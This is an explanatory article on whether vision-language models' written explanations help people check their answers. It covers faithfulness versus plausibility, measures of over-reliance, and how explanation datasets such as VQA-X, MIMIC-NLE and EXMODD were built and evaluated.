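# Do natural-language explanations make multimodal AI answers easier to audit?

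## What does it take to check a multimodal AI's answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It is a type of multimodal AI, meaning AI that works with more than one type of input. People use VLMs to ask questions about photographs, get descriptions of rooms they cannot see, draft readings of X-rays and screen uploaded pictures for harmful content. A VLM can also write an explanation, which is text that it gives as the reason for its answer.

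VLMs make mistakes, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Many researchers hope that reading an explanation will help people decide whether to believe the answer. The European Union's data protection regulation also refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", which *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) quotes as one motive for research on explainable AI. Experiments can test whether explanations make answers easier to check, but some terms need defining first.

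### Explanations written before and after the answer

In a standard VLM, a vision encoder compresses the image into numerical features, one set for each patch (*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A projector, often a small neural network, converts those features into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it.

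That last dependence is why the order of answer and explanation matters. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, write the two orders compactly, with I for the image, Q for the question, a for the answer and E for the explanation:

- IQ → Ea is a chain of thought. The model writes the explanation first, and the answer is conditioned on it.
- IQ → aE is a post-hoc explanation. The answer already stands when the model writes the first word of the explanation.

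A post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still correctly describe what did. A chain of thought comes before the answer and could have influenced it, but the order doesn't guarantee that it did. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) started models off with a misleading line of reasoning and let them continue from there. Many of the correct answers that followed came after reasoning that had settled on a different option, so a checker who relied on the reasoning would have rejected them.

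There is also some evidence that VLMs use the image more when writing explanations than when choosing answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found this in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, and the gap was wider for chains of thought. So an explanation full of visual detail may accompany an answer that depends little on the image.

### Who is checking

Auditability is how well a particular checker, with the access and time they have, can tell right answers from wrong ones and find what went wrong in the wrong ones. So the same answer and explanation can be easy for one person to audit and impossible for another.

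A user who sees the image can check each visual detail in the explanation against it. For everyday photographs, this user could often have answered the question alone, in which case the explanation can only save effort or point out something they overlooked. A user who does not see the image, such as a blind person with a phone camera or someone supervising a robot or software agent from a distance, can only judge whether the text is coherent and fits common sense.

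Only a domain expert can check an AI's answer about a chest X-ray. For this reason, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students for *Fool Me Once?* who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They knew enough to disagree with the AI but might still want its help.

A dataset inspector reviews records that combine images, questions and explanations, and decides whether the collection is fit for training or testing a model. The inspector may have a reference answer, and worries more about recurring faults than about any one record. A safety reviewer decides whether a model was right to block or allow an image. The reviewer needs both the image and the written policy, since the same image can be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another.

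The importance of access has a formal side. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it improves decisions. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how every signal relates to the truth and always takes the best action. Let R be the expected payoff of that reasoner, X the full input, Ŷ the model's answer and Z an explanation computed from the two. Then

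R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

For an ideal reasoner who has the input and the answer, an explanation adds nothing, because everything in it was already in one or the other. Real people miss things, get tired, and do not know what a shadow on a lung means. An explanation can help a checker who has the full input only by making up for such limits. A checker who can't see the image may learn something about it from the explanation, but has nothing to verify it against.

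The definition should include time because people try to save it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch, many won't bother. In one of their experiments, participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made people less likely to accept wrong answers only in the largest mazes, where finding the route without help was laborious.

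### One wrong answer and four properties

He and colleagues give an example of how much a reader can miss in a short explanation. A model is shown a photo of a building with a clock on it and asked whether the time of day is morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. The right answer is afternoon, but the model answers "noon". It explains that the sun is at its highest point at noon, that a clock on the building indicates the time, and that the lighting and shadows suggest a sun at its peak.

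Most readers without the photo would find this convincing. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model was correct.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what led the model to its answer. The shadows may have led the model to "noon", or it may have answered "noon" because that was a common answer to questions of this kind in the training data, and only added the shadows to its explanation afterwards. Nobody can tell which by rereading the text. Researchers have to use indirect tests because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, they cannot observe the decision process directly.

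Visual grounding is the degree to which the visual details an explanation mentions are in the image. The explanation here is only partly grounded, because the image shows the clock it mentions but not the midday shadows.

Factual correctness is broader and includes claims that a reader cannot check from the picture alone. For example, the claim that the sun is highest around noon is true whatever the photo shows. Medical explanations depend mostly on this kind of claim. An X-ray may contain the pale patch that the explanation mentions, but the explanation may be wrong that such a patch indicates pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate the factual correctness of each explanation separately from whether the AI's finding was right, and the two did not always match. In one case the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly. In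 another it correctly identified aspiration but explained it badly.

An explanation can also have one of the other properties without the rest. Suppose the model had written only that there is a clock on the building. That is grounded in the image, but it gives no reason to prefer noon to afternoon because it leaves out where the hands point. Or suppose the model had written that "noon" is the usual answer to such questions. That is a weak argument for the answer, but if it were faithful, it would be the most useful explanation an auditor could get.

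Sieker and colleagues produced a clearer example of grounding without faithfulness. They gave VLMs greyscale versions of colour images, and the explanations still mentioned colours, such as green trees. If the colour matches the original photo, a person looking at that photo will mark the detail correct. But the model received only the greyscale version, so it cannot have used colour in the image to reach its answer.

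*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the classic statement of the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. It points to systems that learn to explain from examples of human explanations. This training rewards text that resembles what people write, so it favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. To show the danger of confusing the two, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, worse than an obviously bad one, which might have put the judge on guard. The paper also concludes that asking people to rate explanations can never measure faithfulness. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision wouldn't need the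 explanation, so people who do need it can only report how convincing it sounds.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps a checker tell whether an answer is right only if the checker would see something different in it when the answer is wrong. None of the four properties quite matches this requirement.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlights are unfaithful by design, but users would still do better with them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg use this example to warn against inferring faithfulness from user performance. It also shows that an explanation's usefulness for checking depends on a correlation between how it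 looks and whether the output is right.

Numbers show how strong the correlation has to be. Take an illustrative model that is right 70% of the time. Suppose that 20% of its explanations for right answers contain a false visual detail, such as the midday shadows in the clock photo, and that 60% of its explanations for wrong answers do. The checker sees the image and spots every false detail. Out of 100 answers:

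| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detail found | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| No false detail found | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 32 answers with a false detail, 14 are right, so finding one lowers the chance of a right answer from 70% to about 44%. Of the 68 without one, 56 are right, and the chance rises to about 82%. In the usual notation of conditional probability, the lower figure is

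P(right | detail) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44.

False details help a checker judge answers, but less than it may seem. A checker who rejects every answer with a false detail and accepts the rest makes 74 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 70 for accepting every answer unread. The 74 assumes that the checker catches every false detail. If the checker misses half of them at random, finding none raises the chance that an answer is right only from 70% to 75%. A checker who cannot see the image finds no false details by this method, and so still makes 70 correct decisions out of 100.

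Now suppose the two rates are equal, so that 20% of explanations contain a false detail whether the answer is right or wrong. Among answers whose explanations contain one, 14 are right and 6 are wrong, which is again 70% right. Among the remaining answers, 70% are also right. Checking for false details therefore can't help anyone separate right answers from wrong ones, however persuasive the explanations are.

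Agreement between an AI's separate assessments can make people more likely to follow its advice, even when that agreement is uninformative. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that had assessed the photographs and the technical specifications separately and then together. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so agreement carried no information about correctness. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often.

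### Counting the errors

A checker can fail by accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance). In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is a behavior and differs from trust, since someone may distrust a system but still follow it to save time. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for counting which answers people accept and reject.

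Researchers use different measures of how often people accept wrong AI answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers accepted by the number of wrong answers shown. A study by He and colleagues instead reports a fraction of all interactions, excluding "unsure" responses. The choice of denominator makes a large difference. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's overall advice accepted wrong advice on 14.1% of all trials. The advice was wrong on a quarter of trials, so they accepted about 56% of the wrong advice.

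Other measures depend on what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found them split, with ten looking only at final decisions, ten following a scheme that takes account of the first judgement, and two using a third approach built around the AI's influence on the person. The scheme with first judgements has two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

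- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose someone looks at the clock photo, wrongly thinks "noon", and agrees when the model also answers "noon". Under the simpler count, this person has over-relied on the AI, but neither ratio includes them because the AI didn't change their answer. Excluding them makes sense for measuring influence, but it leaves out an important failure for auditing, since the checker still accepted a wrong answer.

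How often a person accepts wrong answers by guessing also depends on the task. Someone who flips a coin to decide whether to accept each answer will accept half of the wrong ones on average, while someone who picks at random among the four exits in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes will choose the AI's wrong answer only a quarter of the time.

Overall accuracy, the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, can hide how well people tell right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only the overall advice made the right decision 61.8% of the time, while those who also saw the separate assessments, with an explanation for each, did so 66.9% of the time. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). Their accuracy was higher mostly because they agreed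 with the AI more, and the AI was usually right. Accepting every piece of advice would have produced the right decision 75% of the time.

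## How are explanations for images collected from people, scene data and medical reports?

Training a VLM to explain its answers requires examples that each contain an image, a question, an answer and a reason. Researchers usually add the reasons to an existing collection of images with questions or labels. They get the reasons from paid online workers, computer records of artificial scenes, or doctors.

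### Asking crowd workers

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built two early datasets, VQA-X and ACT-X, in *Multimodal Explanations*. VQA-X takes its photographs and questions from VQA, a large visual question answering dataset. Many VQA questions have answers that people struggle to explain, such as the color of a banana. Park and colleagues therefore looked for questions that, according to earlier annotations, a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photos for which the same question has different answers. For example, the question may be whether the water is calm, with waves in one photo and a smooth surface in the other. A system that has memorized one reason for each question will fail on one photo of the pair.

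For VQA-X, workers saw the photo, the question and the answer. They then wrote a sentence or clause that could follow the word "because", according to an earlier account of the project, *Attentive Explanations* (2017). The dataset has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs on 28,180 images. The explanations average about nine words. Most training pairs have one explanation, while validation and test pairs have three.

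ACT-X covers 397 activities in 18,030 photos, with three explanations per photo and 54,090 in total. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity. For both datasets, workers also outlined the parts of some images that best justified the answer, and Park and colleagues kept these outlines for evaluation.

Raters for *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for comparing explanation models, judged that 91.4% of a sample of explanations from VQA-X justified the answer at least weakly. But many could be guessed without seeing the photo. For example, one question asks what a woman is doing, and the answer is "surfing". The explanation is that she is riding a wave on a surfboard, which a model can learn to write from the answer alone.

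### Reusing explanations written for text

*e-ViL* also introduces e-SNLI-VE, a dataset more than ten times the size of VQA-X, built mostly from existing data. It starts from SNLI, in which each entry pairs a photo caption with a second sentence, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the caption shows that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if it shows that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" if it shows neither. A later dataset, e-SNLI, added a human explanation of each label, and another, SNLI-VE, replaced each caption with the photo it described. e-SNLI-VE combines the explanations from e-SNLI with the photos from SNLI-VE.

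A photo shows more than its caption describes, so a label that fits the caption can be wrong for the photo. For example, one caption mentions a man and woman getting married, and the hypothesis is that they are inside a church. "Neutral" is right based on that caption alone, but another caption of the same photo mentions an open-air wedding, so the label for the photo should be "contradiction". In a sample of 535 entries that the researchers checked by hand, 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. After a simple merge, 36% of the explanations were incorrect and another 22% were correct but clearly not the best choice.

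For the validation and test sets, the researchers paid workers to redo the neutral entries. Each worker chose a label, highlighted the words in the hypothesis that led them to choose it, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Three workers handled each entry, and every batch of ten included an entry with a known answer as a check. The researchers took the majority label and dropped the roughly 5% of entries for which all three workers chose different labels. This process changed 39% of the neutral labels.

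Hand-checking the 400,000 or so training entries would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic filters there:

- **False neutrals.** Each photo has five captions. A language model compared each caption with the hypothesis, and the filter removed a "neutral" entry when the five scores for entailment, or for contradiction, added up to more than 2. This cut the error rate among neutral labels from 39% to 24% in the hand-checked sample, but only to 30% when the researchers tested it against the workers' new labels.
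- **Talk about wording.** An explanation that contains "synonym" or "rephrasing" is usually about a caption that is no longer there. This filter removed 4.6% of all entries.
- **Near-copies.** If the caption and hypothesis are almost identical, the explanation tends to repeat them both. Removing such entries reduced the share of bad explanations for entailment by 4.2%.
- **Uncertain cases.** The last filter removed entries for which the language model's verdict varied a lot between the five captions. Bad explanations for contradictions fell by 5.1%.

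The finished dataset has 430,796 entries. Raters accepted 82.8% of its explanations at least weakly, a smaller share than for VQA-X. Some of the noise comes from the task itself, so filtering could not remove it. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 entries, all three agreed on only 54.

Reusing existing data can also add visual evidence to textual explanations. *Multimodal Rationales for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (Li, Vosselman and Yang, 2025) presents MRVQA, a model that gives an answer, a textual rationale and boxes around the relevant objects. Its training data extend VQA-E, whose explanations come from image captions. Many of the photos in VQA-E already had hand-drawn boxes around objects in 80 categories, so the researchers had to match the boxes to the explanations.

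One example question is about the color of the head of "the right sheep". The software extracts the noun "sheep", matches it to the sheep category and retrieves boxes for both sheep in the photo. A person then deletes the box around the wrong one. In another case, the explanation mentions only a man on a wave, so the software finds the man and a person adds the surfboard. Two annotators spent two weeks on such corrections. The resulting dataset has 33,726 question-answer pairs on 20,367 images, with an average of 2.8 boxes each.

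Boxes help a checker who can see the image, since they show which object the text refers to, but they don't correct errors in the text. *e-ViL* left VQA-E out of its benchmark because an earlier evaluation had found that only about two-thirds of VQA-E's reference explanations supported the answer. Three annotators who rated 200 samples for Li and colleagues judged the reference rationales more favorably, giving them 4.44 out of 5 for correctness and 3.93 for how well they complemented the answer.

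### Computing explanations from a known scene

Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) built *CLEVR-X* to avoid human error in explanations altogether. As an example of such error, they cite an e-SNLI-VE explanation that reads "If a woman holds a child she is holding a child." CLEVR-X extends CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn pictures of three to ten simple objects. Each picture comes with a scene graph, which is a complete record of the objects' sizes, colors, materials, shapes and relative positions. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from the scene graph.

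Salewski and colleagues run the program and log what it finds. One question mentions a purple metallic ball and asks how many cyan objects are to the right of it. The program works as follows:

1. Find the object that is purple, metallic and a ball.
2. Find everything to the right of it.
3. Keep only the cyan objects. One is left, a cylinder.
4. Count them. The answer is 1.

The log now holds all the evidence for the answer, and a filter selects which details to mention. It keeps "purple" and "metallic" because they appear in the question, and leaves out the ball's size. It includes the cylinder's shape to give the sentence a noun, and leaves out the other objects to the right of the ball because step 3 discarded them. A template then turns the remaining details into a sentence saying that there is a cyan cylinder "on the right side of the purple metallic ball". The software varies synonyms,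 templates and the order of objects to produce up to ten versions for each question. CLEVR-X contains about 3.6 million explanations for 850,000 questions on 85,000 images, written with only 96 different words.

The sentences are correct by construction, but people might still find them hard to follow. Salewski and colleagues tested this with 134 online workers, who answered a question about a picture and then chose between two explanations. In the completeness test, one explanation lacked an object that the answer depended on, and participants picked the complete one 92.19% of the time. In the relevance test, one explanation came from a similar question about a different picture, and participants picked the relevant one 92.52% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both tests.

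These results are good, but they are also an early sign of how hard checking can be. Participants could see the whole picture, which had at most ten plain objects, and spent about two minutes on each task. When the question compared two counts, such as whether there are more cubes than red balls, they still chose the explanation with the missing object 23% of the time.

### Extracting reasons from radiology reports

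Crowd workers can't explain a chest X-ray, and radiologists are expensive. But radiologists already write down reasons in their reports. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, extracted these to make MIMIC-NLE, which Kayser later used in the study with 85 doctors and medical students. They started with 227,827 reports and kept fewer than 3% of the candidate sentences:

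| Step | Image-sentence pairs left |
|---|---|
| Start from the two descriptive parts of each report | 1,383,533 |
| Drop sentences in which details were hidden for privacy | 1,304,465 |
| Drop sentences about the patient's history, further care or how the scan was done | 1,007,002 |
| Keep sentences that pass the explanation rules | 43,612 |
| Drop repeats within the same report | 39,094 |
| Drop cases with no frontal X-ray | 38,003 |

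The program CheXbert first tags each sentence with the findings it mentions, from a list of 14. Explanation rules then identify which finding is the diagnosis and which is the evidence. If a sentence mentions consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia, the consolidation is nearly always evidence for the pneumonia. The relationship between consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) is harder to determine, because either one may explain the other or a third finding may explain both. Kayser and colleagues worked with a radiologist to chart reliable evidence relationships, reviewed 121 combinations of findings, and chose 12 rules. For less reliable combinations, the sentence must also contain a phrase such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for".

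One of the researchers checked 100 of the extracted explanations and found that 92% correctly used the tagged evidence to explain the tagged diagnosis. A clinician also rated explanations for 50 X-rays without knowing which came from radiologists' reports and which from models. The radiologists' sentences averaged only 3.20 out of 5, and the best of three models averaged 2.90.

Kayser and colleagues attribute the low rating mainly to disagreement between the clinician and the radiologist who wrote the report, partly because the clinician lacked the patient's history. Some sentences also mentioned changes since an earlier scan, which nobody can verify from one image. The radiologists had written for colleagues with access to the patient's records, so a sentence that gave those colleagues a good reason can be impossible to audit without the records.

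Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) found in *WeNLEX* that about 15% of the extracted sentences have no evidence tag. Some of these give no reason. One reads "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which is phrased like an explanation but doesn't name the findings. Others contain evidence that CheXbert has no tag for. The tagged evidence is very repetitive. Around 77% of all the explanations cite lung opacity, a general term for a pale area on the image, so a model can match the reference evidence most of the time by always mentioning an opacity.

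### Recording radiologists as they think

A radiologist's report contains conclusions and some reasons for them, but little about how the radiologist searched the image. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded this search by asking 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to talk through chest X-rays while dragging a cursor over whatever they were looking at. Software transcribed the speech and linked each cursor position to the words spoken at that moment. The radiologists corrected their transcripts, the platform rejected empty or incomplete entries, and a panel of 20 board-certified radiologists reviewed the results. The dataset covers 50,312 images, with 103,592 transcripts (median length 117 words) and 6.6 million cursor positions.

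These recordings are closer to a record of real reasoning than the other explanations described so far, because the radiologists explained answers they were working out themselves, whereas VQA-X workers were given the answer and had to defend it. However, the cursor marks only where radiologists chose to point and misses quick, unconscious eye movements. The platform also supplied a template for the reasoning, and after about two minutes it made the original radiology report available in a side panel. Three-quarters of the transcripts took at least two and a half minutes, so in most cases the radiologist could have read someone else's conclusion before finishing their own account.

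The recordings also cast doubt on whether each image has one correct explanation. Up to 36 people read the same image. They agreed closely on pneumothorax, or air around the lung (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but much less on pneumonia (0.30). They also tended to word their reasoning about the same image quite differently. The other datasets often have only one reference explanation for each answer, which hides this variety.

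### What a model learns from human reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about learning from human explanations applies to all these datasets: a model's explanations may become more plausible without becoming more faithful. The usual training method shows why. For an X-ray model trained on MIMIC-NLE, it minimizes

−Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, X, d)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the radiologist's sentence, X is the image in numerical form and d is the diagnosis in the report. The model improves by giving a higher probability to each word the radiologist wrote. Nothing in the formula refers to how the model itself would have arrived at d. After training, the model's own prediction takes the place of d, and the model writes what a radiologist would probably have written in support of it.

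Rio-Torto and colleagues make this argument about medical explanations, and point out that it matters most when the model is wrong. A dataset of reasons for correct answers has no examples of why a model made a mistake, and nobody could write them in advance because different models make different mistakes. But people audit answers because some of them are wrong. In one example from Park and colleagues, the model mistook another activity for vacuuming, pointed to an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and wrote a justification to match. The resemblance may have caused the error, but the model would have learned to write the same kind of sentence even if it hadn't.

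CLEVR-X has the same problem. Its explanations record exactly how CLEVR's program reached each answer, but a neural network trained on them may reach its answers in some other way. One such network, asked whether there were any small matte cubes, wrongly answered "yes" and explained that there was a small matte cube.

*e-ViL* provides more direct evidence that a model can learn to write convincing explanations without detailed visual input. One of the four models in the benchmark received only a list of the objects a detector had found in the image, with no image features. People still rated its explanations higher on average than those of two models that did receive image features (62.8 out of 100, against 59.2 and 60.1).

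*Attentive Explanations* (2016), an early draft of the work by Park and colleagues, separates explanations that justify an answer from introspective ones, which describe how the model reached it. It classes the model's text as justification and only the model's attention map as introspective.

### Whether human reasons can still improve the model

Training a model on human reasons might change how it works, even if it can't guarantee that an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The best-known evidence comes from Park and colleagues. Their system first answers the question, then passes the image, question and answer to a second module, which produces an attention map (a grid of weights over the image) and uses it to write the explanation. They trained this module with written explanations as the only targets and never showed it the regions that people had outlined,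 but its maps matched those regions better than the answering model's maps did. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.34 compared with 0.22 on VQA-X, and 0.39 compared with 0.01 on ACT-X.

So learning to write reasons can teach a system to find the evidence that people would point to, which helps someone check the answer against the image. But the improvement is in the explanation module, which runs after the answer is fixed. The answering model's own map scored lower, and the model may still have relied on something else.

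Researchers can train the two parts together, so that errors in the explanation also adjust the part that answers. Kayser and colleagues hoped this would make their X-ray classifier learn features that support a radiologist's reasoning. Of their three combined models, one classified X-rays slightly better than the classifier alone and two did slightly worse. In *e-ViL*, training on answers and explanations together usually made little difference to accuracy, although one model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 48.9% on questions about film scenes. Such gains suggest that explanations can carry useful information about the task, but they do not show that the finished model's explanations accurately describe how it reaches its answers.

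Sharma and colleagues tested the effect on grounding more directly by blacking out the part of an X-ray that showed the disease and checking whether models still reported it. The original VLM did so in 19.6% of cases, compared with 6% after training on the radiologists' transcripts and 4% after training on transcripts and cursor positions, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Training on human reasoning therefore seems to have made the model's findings depend more on what was visible. However, when given no image at all, every model they tested still described disease every time.

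Adding cursor positions to the training improved the model's grounding but didn't make it rely on the same image regions as radiologists. Sharma and colleagues compared the radiologists' cursor positions with saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the regions of an image that most influenced the model's output. The average correlation was already close to zero (0.083) when the model was trained on transcripts alone, and it was −0.004 when cursor positions were added.

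Some researchers have tried to train for faithfulness instead. The WeNLEX system by Rio-Torto and colleagues turns each explanation into a synthetic X-ray and feeds it to the classifier. It then penalizes the explanation if the classifier's internal features or prediction differ from those for the original image. The explanations are trained to match the classifier's prediction, whether or not it is correct. Human explanations guide only the style, and the system uses as few as five per diagnosis. When the classifier was fixed, WeNLEX scored 9.4 out of 100 at naming the evidence the classifier had predicted, slightly below the 10.4 of a fully supervised model. It scored slightly above that model, at 10.6, only when the classifier was trained alongside it.

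*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses no human explanations. It proposes testing each candidate explanation of an image classifier's output by measuring how strongly the concept it describes influences the classifier's prediction. This checks explanations against the model instead of against what a person would have said, but it requires access to the model's internal features, which users of commercial VLMs usually don't have.

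## How are image, dialogue and explanation datasets generated by machine?

Writing explanations by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers have language models write them instead. In *EXMODD*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this approach to build a dataset of 9,989 short conversations about photographs, each with an explanation, for about $13.80 in model fees. They expected the explanations to make the data easier to inspect by hand.

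### The EXMODD pipeline

Each conversation opens with a remark from Image-Chat, an earlier dataset in which people chatted about photos. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote the reply and then explained it. A casual remark has no single right reply, but a reply can still be wrong about what the photo shows.

GPT-3.5 accepted only text, so the researchers had to turn each photo into words first:

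1. Three vision tools process the photo. BLIP2 writes a sentence about the whole scene, GRIT writes short captions for individual objects, and Semantic Segment Anything labels each region with a category.
2. GPT-3.5 combines their output into a paragraph.
3. GPT-3.5 receives the paragraph and the opening remark. The prompt asks for a reply of no more than 16 words and an explanation of why it was generated, and discourages generic replies such as "Why do you say that?"
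4. The researchers check that the output has a line for the reply followed by a line for the explanation. If it doesn't, they generate it again or drop it.

GPT-3.5 followed the format 96.8% of the time. Its replies average about 15 words and its explanations about 35. Each conversation took roughly a minute and cost about a seventh of a cent in GPT-3.5 fees, excluding the cost of the computers that ran the vision tools.

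These explanations are post-hoc, since the reply comes first. They are also one step further from the image than a VLM's post-hoc explanations, because GPT-3.5 was given only a description of it. The quality control in step 4 checks only format, so a well-formatted conversation about something that isn't in the photo goes into the dataset.

### How a goat became a bear

Yin and colleagues publish three of their failures. In one, the photo shows a goat, and the person opens with "Wonder if that goat has a hot date tonight?" The image-to-text step wrongly labeled the goat as a bear. GPT-3.5 then replied that the animal was a bear, not a goat, and that they should be careful not to disturb it. In its explanation, it wrote that the speaker had misidentified the animal, and that the reply corrected the mistake and showed concern for the safety of both the speaker and the bear.

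The explanation is fluent and fits the reply, and the reply fits the description. The only sign of an error is the remark by the person, who had seen the photo, and the explanation treats that remark as the mistake. An inspector would probably believe the explanation without seeing the photo, but with it could find the error from the reply alone.

In another conversation, the person says "Great dog you have", and GPT-3.5 replies that the animal is a peacock. It explains that the person mistook the peacock for a dog and that the reply corrects them. Yin and colleagues mark no error here. GPT-3.5 therefore gave almost the same explanation for a right correction and a wrong one, so an inspector can't tell from the wording which was right.

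A third explanation is more useful. The vision tools mistook a cup for a cat, and GPT-3.5 replied that it would love to pet the cat. The explanation describes the cat as a detail "mentioned in the scene description". This doesn't reveal the error, but an inspector who looks at the photo and finds no cat can use it to trace the error to the description.

### Do the explanations make inspection easier?

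Three people each judged whether 200 randomly chosen explanations were reasonable. They accepted 92.5%, 94.0% and 96.5%, rejecting 15, 12 and 7 respectively. Yin and colleagues traced most of the rejected explanations to the image-to-text step. If the sample is typical, the full dataset contains roughly 350 to 750 unreasonable explanations. Yin and colleagues consider such errors acceptable noise, since people also misread photos.

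These ratings show that most of the explanations make sense, but not that they help anyone inspect the data. To test whether they do, researchers could give two groups of inspectors the same conversations, with explanations for only one group, and compare how many bad conversations each group finds and how long it takes. Yin and colleagues report no such comparison in the paper or its appendix. Two years later, *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark in which VLMs give rationales in several languages, still presented their value for evaluating answers as a hypothesis.

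*Graphionale* (2026) offers more relevant evidence, though from different tasks. Coders examined 180 machine-written rationales for problems that included logic questions and visual puzzles. Of the 60 rationales for wrong answers, 26 (43%) contained invented or incorrect evidence, while almost none of the 120 rationales for right answers did. Discarding those 26 would reduce the share of wrong answers from 33% (60 of 180) to about 22% (34 of about 154). This suggests that some machine-written rationales contain usable warning signs. But the coders also found that 10 of the rationales for right answers made claims about subtle visual details that nobody could reliably verify from the image.

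Yin and colleagues also report a positive correlation between a model's ability to explain conversations and the quality of its replies. This would matter to an inspector if it were true. Their evidence comes from three small image-and-text models trained on EXMODD to write both explanations and replies. The explanation score below measures word overlap with GPT-3.5's explanations. Coherence measures how well a reply fits the opening remark, and diversity is the share of three-word sequences in the replies that are distinct.

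| Model | Explanation score | Reply coherence | Reply diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 51.27 | 0.810 | 0.379 |
| ALBEF | 47.84 | 0.803 | 0.447 |
| GIT | 45.42 | 0.760 | 0.567 |

The models rank in the same order for explanations and coherence, but in the opposite order for diversity. With only three models, the match with coherence could be chance, since two random rankings of three items match one time in six. The match also depends on the amount of training data. Yin and colleagues trained the models on ten amounts of data, and ALBEF's replies were more coherent than BLIP's on five of them.

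The measures also have problems. A model gets a high explanation score by writing like GPT-3.5, which never received the photos. The coherence measure ignores the photo, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, so a reply about a bear that isn't in the photo can score well. Comparing models also wouldn't show an inspector whether the conversations with poor explanations in a dataset are the ones with poor replies.

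### Reasons for sharing a picture or refusing a request

Another early dataset, *DialogCC* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2022), used machine-written reasons when adding pictures to conversations that had none. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find turns in each conversation where a speaker might naturally share a picture. For each turn, GPT-4 named the speaker, gave a reason for sharing a picture there, and described a suitable picture. The researchers then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to find images that fit the description.

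GPT-4 therefore wrote the rationale before there was an image. The rationale can help an inspector decide whether a picture belongs at that point in the conversation, but it can't show that the chosen picture is a good one. These turns have an average of 4.77 images each, and the images in a turn all share one rationale. After someone says "I love a dog", for example, one image might show a chihuahua and another a poodle.

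Lee and colleagues had people rate the rationale and the images separately in 250 samples. The rationales scored 3.41 out of 4 for relevance and the images 3.30. Agreement between raters was modest, averaging 0.39 out of a possible 1 across the questions.

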